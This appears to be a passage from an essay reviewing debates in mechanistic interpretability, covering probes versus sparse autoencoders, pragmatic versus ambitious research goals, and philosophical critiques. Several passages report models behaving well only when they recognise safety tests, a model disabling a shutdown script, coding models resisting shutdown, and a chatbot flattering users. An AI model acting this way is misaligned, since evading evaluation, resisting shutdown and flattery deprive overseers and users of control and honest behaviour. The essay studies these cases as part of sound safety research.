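In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the meaning in advance, so the results are mainly about teaching words to models rather than learning words from them. The most interesting case was a word for responses to which a stronger model would assign a higher probability, an idea that has no everyday name but that the researchers had defined with a formula. With the new word, the model produced such responses 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the researchers put examples in the prompt instead. We don't yet have a reliable way to find concepts that are unique to a model, and naming one wouldn't tell us what it means.

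### Which objections survive

Familiar terms do not always replace the mathematics. Someone who learns that a small network adds numbers by rotating them around a circle can use the formula for that rotation to predict the network's mistakes and then check the weights. The image of a clock makes the formula easier to remember. Like Dijkstra's chessboard, it is harmless because every part that matters has an exact definition.

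McDermott's objection still stands in full. Hesse's method requires us to keep known similarities separate from possible ones, while Páez and Zerilli both require an account to make accurate predictions. None of them gives us a reason to name part of a model after an ability before anyone has shown that the part has it. Researchers can easily avoid this by reporting what they found under a neutral label and then arguing for the more suggestive word.

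Experiments are needed to find out whether such analogies actually mislead readers. The studies Páez cites tested heat maps and other explanations of individual decisions, not words like "plans". A direct test would be fairly easy. An experimenter could tell one group that a model plans its rhymes, tell another only what happened when researchers changed the activation, and ask both to predict what the model will do in situations where it behaves differently from a poet. Less accurate predictions from the first group would show that describing the model as planning had misled them.

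The replies are weakest when a model relies on something that doesn't correspond to any human idea. A simplification is safe only if we know roughly where it fails, and a new word is useful only if people can learn its meaning from examples. People can sometimes learn such ideas, as they did from AlphaZero's strategies, but those people were among the world's best chess players, and chess has clear rules and results. For a less familiar idea in a language model, we might find an English phrase that fits nearly every case we check but be unable to tell from the phrase where it stops being true.

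## Full understanding or useful tools: what the field should aim for

Mechanistic interpretability began as an attempt to find out how whole networks work. In December 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, one of the best-known groups in the field, announced that it had stopped pursuing that goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team proposes that researchers start from a practical problem in AI safety and use whatever method solves it, even if they learn little about the network. Within days Leo Gao of OpenAI published a defence of the older goal, and the two sides still disagree.

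### A test that the model could recognise

In the team's main example, Anthropic ran its usual tests for harmful behaviour before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the rate had fallen to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts and subtracted this "steering vector" from its activations while it ran. This made the model less likely to recognise that it was being tested, and it then misbehaved about 8% of the time.

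The researchers understood very little of what was happening inside the model and didn't need to understand more. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the steering vector, although the field had spent years on them, partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions. However, the vector might have carried something related to bad behaviour, in which case subtracting it would have caused the misbehaviour rather than revealed it. The DeepMind team doesn't think this happened but says that researchers need to check for it.

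The team had also lost confidence in full reverse-engineering. Autoencoders still leave large errors. When researchers remove one part of a network, other parts often compensate, so the removal doesn't clearly show what that part did. Models now reason at length and use other software, which makes a single task far more complicated than predicting one word. Their behaviour has also become more worth investigating, since some deceive people or detect that they are being tested. The team thinks AI as capable as people could arrive within two to five years, and it wants research that will be useful by then.

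### Measuring progress on proxy tasks

Under the new approach, researchers choose a long-term goal and then a proxy task, a test on today's models that would show progress towards it. If the goal is to find hidden aims in future models, one group can train a model to have a hidden aim and another can try to discover it. A proxy task is good if success would convince the researchers that they were closer to the goal. But success can also mislead them, because a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on such a task and still miss every subtler lie.

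The team tries the simplest methods first. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations. But the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so confusion may not explain every case.

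### Autoencoders against a simpler method

The team's doubts about autoencoders go back to an experiment it published in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to detect whether a user was asking a language model, Gemma 2 9B, for something harmful. The usual tool is a linear probe, which uses a weighted sum of activations. They predicted that a probe limited to a few autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training examples.

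The probes were trained on 4,046 prompts and then tested on 3,850 from other sources. The test prompts included new ways of getting around a model's safety training, and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. Each probe's score was the probability that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5.

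The ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training prompts. A probe with about 20 features could, and it also did well on new prompts of the same kinds, but, contrary to the prediction, it was distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones.

The researchers also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions to see what the reconstructions had lost.

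| Prompts | Drop in score, original autoencoder | Drop in score, autoencoder with extra training on chats |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 0.0009 | 0.0013 |
| New, but of the same kinds | 0.0018 | 0.0024 |
| Unfamiliar kinds | 0.048 | 0.039 |

A drop of 0.048 from 0.999 leaves about 0.951, which means the probe would put roughly one pair in 20 in the wrong order, compared with one in 1,000 for a probe on the real activations. The loss is barely noticeable on familiar prompts, so someone who tested only those would have thought the reconstruction was nearly perfect.

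The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders. One of their features responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. The researchers corrected this and similar flaws before the final test, and the ordinary probe probably benefited. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could also detect such flaws. Across many datasets, their autoencoder probes did worse on average than a standard classifier. They recall in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that autoencoders often looked promising until the team tried hard to find a good alternative.

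Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become "a big convert to probes". But a linear probe needs labelled examples of whatever it is meant to detect, so the team still values autoencoders for finding things nobody has thought to label, such as features that indicate whether a model has information about a particular person. The team's results are good evidence against using autoencoders to detect known concepts, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone could eventually understand a whole network.

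### The case for full understanding

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, defines understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. Both sides could accept this definition, but they disagree about how much knowledge it requires.

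Sharkey and colleagues think reverse-engineering is necessary because networks often solve problems in ways people wouldn't think of. Image models may recognise elephants by their skin texture, or fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Researchers understood the rotation method for modular addition only after finding it in a network. Someone who searches a network for familiar concepts may therefore miss the ones it relies on. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge in their review that the field is still far from most of its goals.

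*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) defends full understanding by comparing the two approaches to ways of fixing software. A programmer can print a few values and guess what went wrong, or use a debugger, which shows the program's state at every step and often reveals that several assumptions were false. Gao thinks we will need something like a debugger to distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour, such as when a model behaves well either because it has good aims or because it is hiding bad ones. He also expects future systems to differ from today's, so we need to know why a safety method works to tell when it will stop working.

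The field has made progress, but that progress is hard to measure. In 2022 researchers explained how a small language model completes sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Their circuit contained over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels. Gao's group now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the group trained its models to have few connections, so these circuits don't show that ordinary models are this simple. Gao says that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise. He sees this as useful because it leaves plenty of room to measure improvement.

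One commenter on Gao's essay doubted that the goal was attainable. A person can't hold all the details of a large model in their head. They could look up only the details relevant to one question, but to be certain of the answer they would also have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere that could change it. The commenter asked how the ambitious approach differs from the pragmatic one if people settle for less certainty. Proofs about small networks face the same difficulty. Gao's programme seems easier to defend as a way to get much better evidence than as a way to reach complete understanding.

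### What automated research could change

*On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), by Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, argues that the field is too young to give up. Ho guessed that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on interpretability full-time. He expected AI agents to take over much of the tedious work of sorting and describing a model's parts, and said Goodfire was already using them. By November 2026, agents were running experiments on neurons in large language models and writing the descriptions.

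*Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) also considers letting people question and edit a model in ordinary language, because neurons and autoencoder features don't always match concepts people can use. It warns that a model's own account of its reasoning is unreliable, so researchers would still have to check the answers against the model's internals.

Agents reduce the labour needed to study a large model in detail, which weakens any objection on those grounds, but they don't shorten the resulting account. If it contains millions of entries that only another AI system can survey, people will have to trust that system. But they could still test its predictions. An agent might predict that changing a certain activation will make a model refuse a request, and a person could check this without reading the rest of the account.

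### When the goal doesn't require an explanation

Some critics think both camps have the wrong goal. The philosopher Maya Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning for algorithms and that people usually want it as a means to something else, such as avoiding discrimination. If we treat interpretability as the goal, we overlook other ways to get what we want. The COMPAS dispute supports this argument, since ProPublica compared error rates for black and white defendants without knowing the formula.

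Krishnan also distinguishes the cause of an output from its justification. In a summary of the paper, Pedeferri (2021) quotes a comparison with someone who, when asked for their reasons, describes how their neurons are firing. The description could be accurate and still not tell us whether the answer was right. But Krishnan doesn't conclude that we should abandon the concept of interpretability.

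*Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that some goals, including safety, require us to know how a system works as a whole. This gives grounds for a reply to Krishnan, who recommends measuring such goals directly. When Anthropic tried to do this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, it got a rate of zero because the model recognised the tests. Krishnan's argument works best when we can measure the outcome we care about and the system can't detect the measurement, as with defendants' later arrests. A language model's behaviour in a safety test may not meet these conditions.

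Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, build on Krishnan's criticism but want to improve the field's methods. They point out that researchers optimise narrow technical measures, such as how closely a surrogate matches a model near one input, then claim that their methods help with broad aims such as trust, though they rarely check the connection. Chen and colleagues suggest treating the methods as diagnostic tools. An X-ray can show a broken bone and a heart monitor can show an irregular rhythm, but neither gives a doctor a general understanding of the patient's health.

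In their workflow, researchers and users first agree on a specific problem and check that ordinary tools can't solve it, then select a method and test whether it solves the problem. The check on ordinary tools matters because one study they cite found that just showing people a model's confidence could compete with dedicated explanations. The DeepMind team reached a similar conclusion four years later.

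However, a diagnostic can find only the kind of fault it was designed to detect. Written descriptions of activations helped researchers at Anthropic discover mistranslated training data, although nobody there had set out to build a tool for finding it. Exploratory methods like this can suggest a possible fault, which a narrower test can then confirm or reject.

### A terabyte and a paragraph

Hendrycks and Hiscott make a more fundamental objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay for AI Frontiers. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists study through large-scale patterns instead of individual molecules. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might be a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, which is more than a billion times smaller. If such a short description were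 enough, they argue, we could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place.

They also argue that summaries leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones, and they think the field's record is poor. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months identifying the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, that were involved in one task. When they changed the task's format slightly, those parts explained the model's performance less well.

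Goodfire replies that biologists have learned a great deal about complex systems by studying them at several levels, and that networks should be easier to study. Potts makes a similar comparison. Goodfire also reports that the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, are unexpectedly ordered and show where a species belongs on the tree of life.

Requiring an explanation to fit in a single paragraph seems too strict, since people use atlases and manuals without memorising them. A short description also doesn't always mean that training would have found a smaller model. The network that added modulo 113, for example, used 512 neurons for a computation we can write in a line of trigonometry. But the point about rare cases is harder to answer. An explanation that leaves out a rare case is little help when that case arises, and we may not notice the omission until then.

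Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop. It looks for patterns across many neurons and uses them to change a model's behaviour. The steering vector that Anthropic used on Sonnet 4.5 is a tool of this kind, so Hendrycks and Hiscott are close to the DeepMind team on practical methods. Their claim that returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent" goes too far. Potts points out that in 2013 researchers used a new attribution method to design a record-setting image classifier. But in August 2025, shortly before the Sonnet 4.5 audit, even Potts had no comparable success in safety to report. When a version of ChatGPT began flattering its users, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as is publicly known, OpenAI fixed it without analysing circuits.

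### The principle of explanatory optimism

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that the ambitious approach is intractable without the principle of explanatory optimism. This is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise, meaning that they handle inputs they weren't trained on. In their view, a network that generalises already contains an explanation of its behaviour in the steps it takes from input to output. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its own steps match the network's activations layer by layer, so matching the output alone is not enough.

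Ayonrinde and Jaburi require explanations of networks to be falsifiable, but the principle itself is hard to falsify. If researchers fail to understand a network, that doesn't refute the principle, because someone else may succeed later. The word "generalise" makes it harder still to refute. They accept that networks may memorise some answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb, so a defender could attribute anything unreadable to one of these.

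We could make the principle testable by deciding in advance who has to understand the network, how long they have and how much error we will accept. We would then remove everything they couldn't explain and test the network on new inputs. If its accuracy on those inputs fell from 90% to 60%, the unexplained parts were helping it to generalise, unless removing them also disrupted the parts that people did understand. One such result would mean little, but if the gap stayed about as large in many networks while researchers gained better tools and more time, it would be strong evidence against the principle.

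The evidence so far is mixed. The principle holds for the small arithmetic networks. For language models, the DeepMind team's impression is that some readable structure accounts for the main features of a model's behaviour, but many messy rules of thumb also affect its performance. Researchers have made little progress in understanding these rules. If they stay unreadable, the principle is true of only part of what language models do, and Hendrycks and Hiscott would say that the unreadable part is the one to worry about.

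### Predictions and patches

The philosopher Imre Lakatos called a research programme progressive if it predicts new facts and some of the predictions come true, and degenerating if it only adjusts its old claims to fit facts others have already found. Interpretability researchers have made enough concrete predictions for us to apply this test to their field.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Removing a few frequencies will destroy a small network's ability to add | Correct |
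| Removing one direction from a language model's activations will stop it refusing harmful requests | Correct |
| Changing a feature for familiar names will affect whether a model answers or says it doesn't know | Correct |
| Probes built on a few autoencoder features will cope better with unfamiliar prompts | Wrong |
| Autoencoders will make it easier to suppress a model's awareness of tests | Wrong |

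The correct predictions were each about a particular mechanism that researchers had already located, while the failed ones were about the benefits of a general method for dividing any model into parts. By Lakatos's standard, the study of particular mechanisms is progressive, although many of its clearest successes are in small networks.

Sparse autoencoders have a more uneven record. Superposition began partly as a patch to preserve the idea that networks have clear features despite their polysemantic neurons. But it also led researchers to expect features that no single neuron represented, and they then used autoencoders to find missing curve detectors in InceptionV1. Later work looks more like patching. The DeepMind team says it spent much of 2024 on designs that reduced reconstruction error, without knowing what a smaller error would allow anyone to do. Cammarata's work on retrained image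 networks has since raised doubts about superposition.

The pragmatic approach doesn't automatically do better on this test. The work on Sonnet 4.5 began when researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. They discovered something important, but no theory had predicted it, and none predicts whether the same technique will work on the next model. The DeepMind team's rule that every exploratory project should end in a checkable prediction would help with this.

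Lakatos thought scientists could keep working on a degenerating programme, since some programmes recover, as long as they admitted its record. Smith and colleagues did so when they published the failure of their own prediction. They still recommend further work on autoencoders, provided it concentrates on why autoencoders fail.
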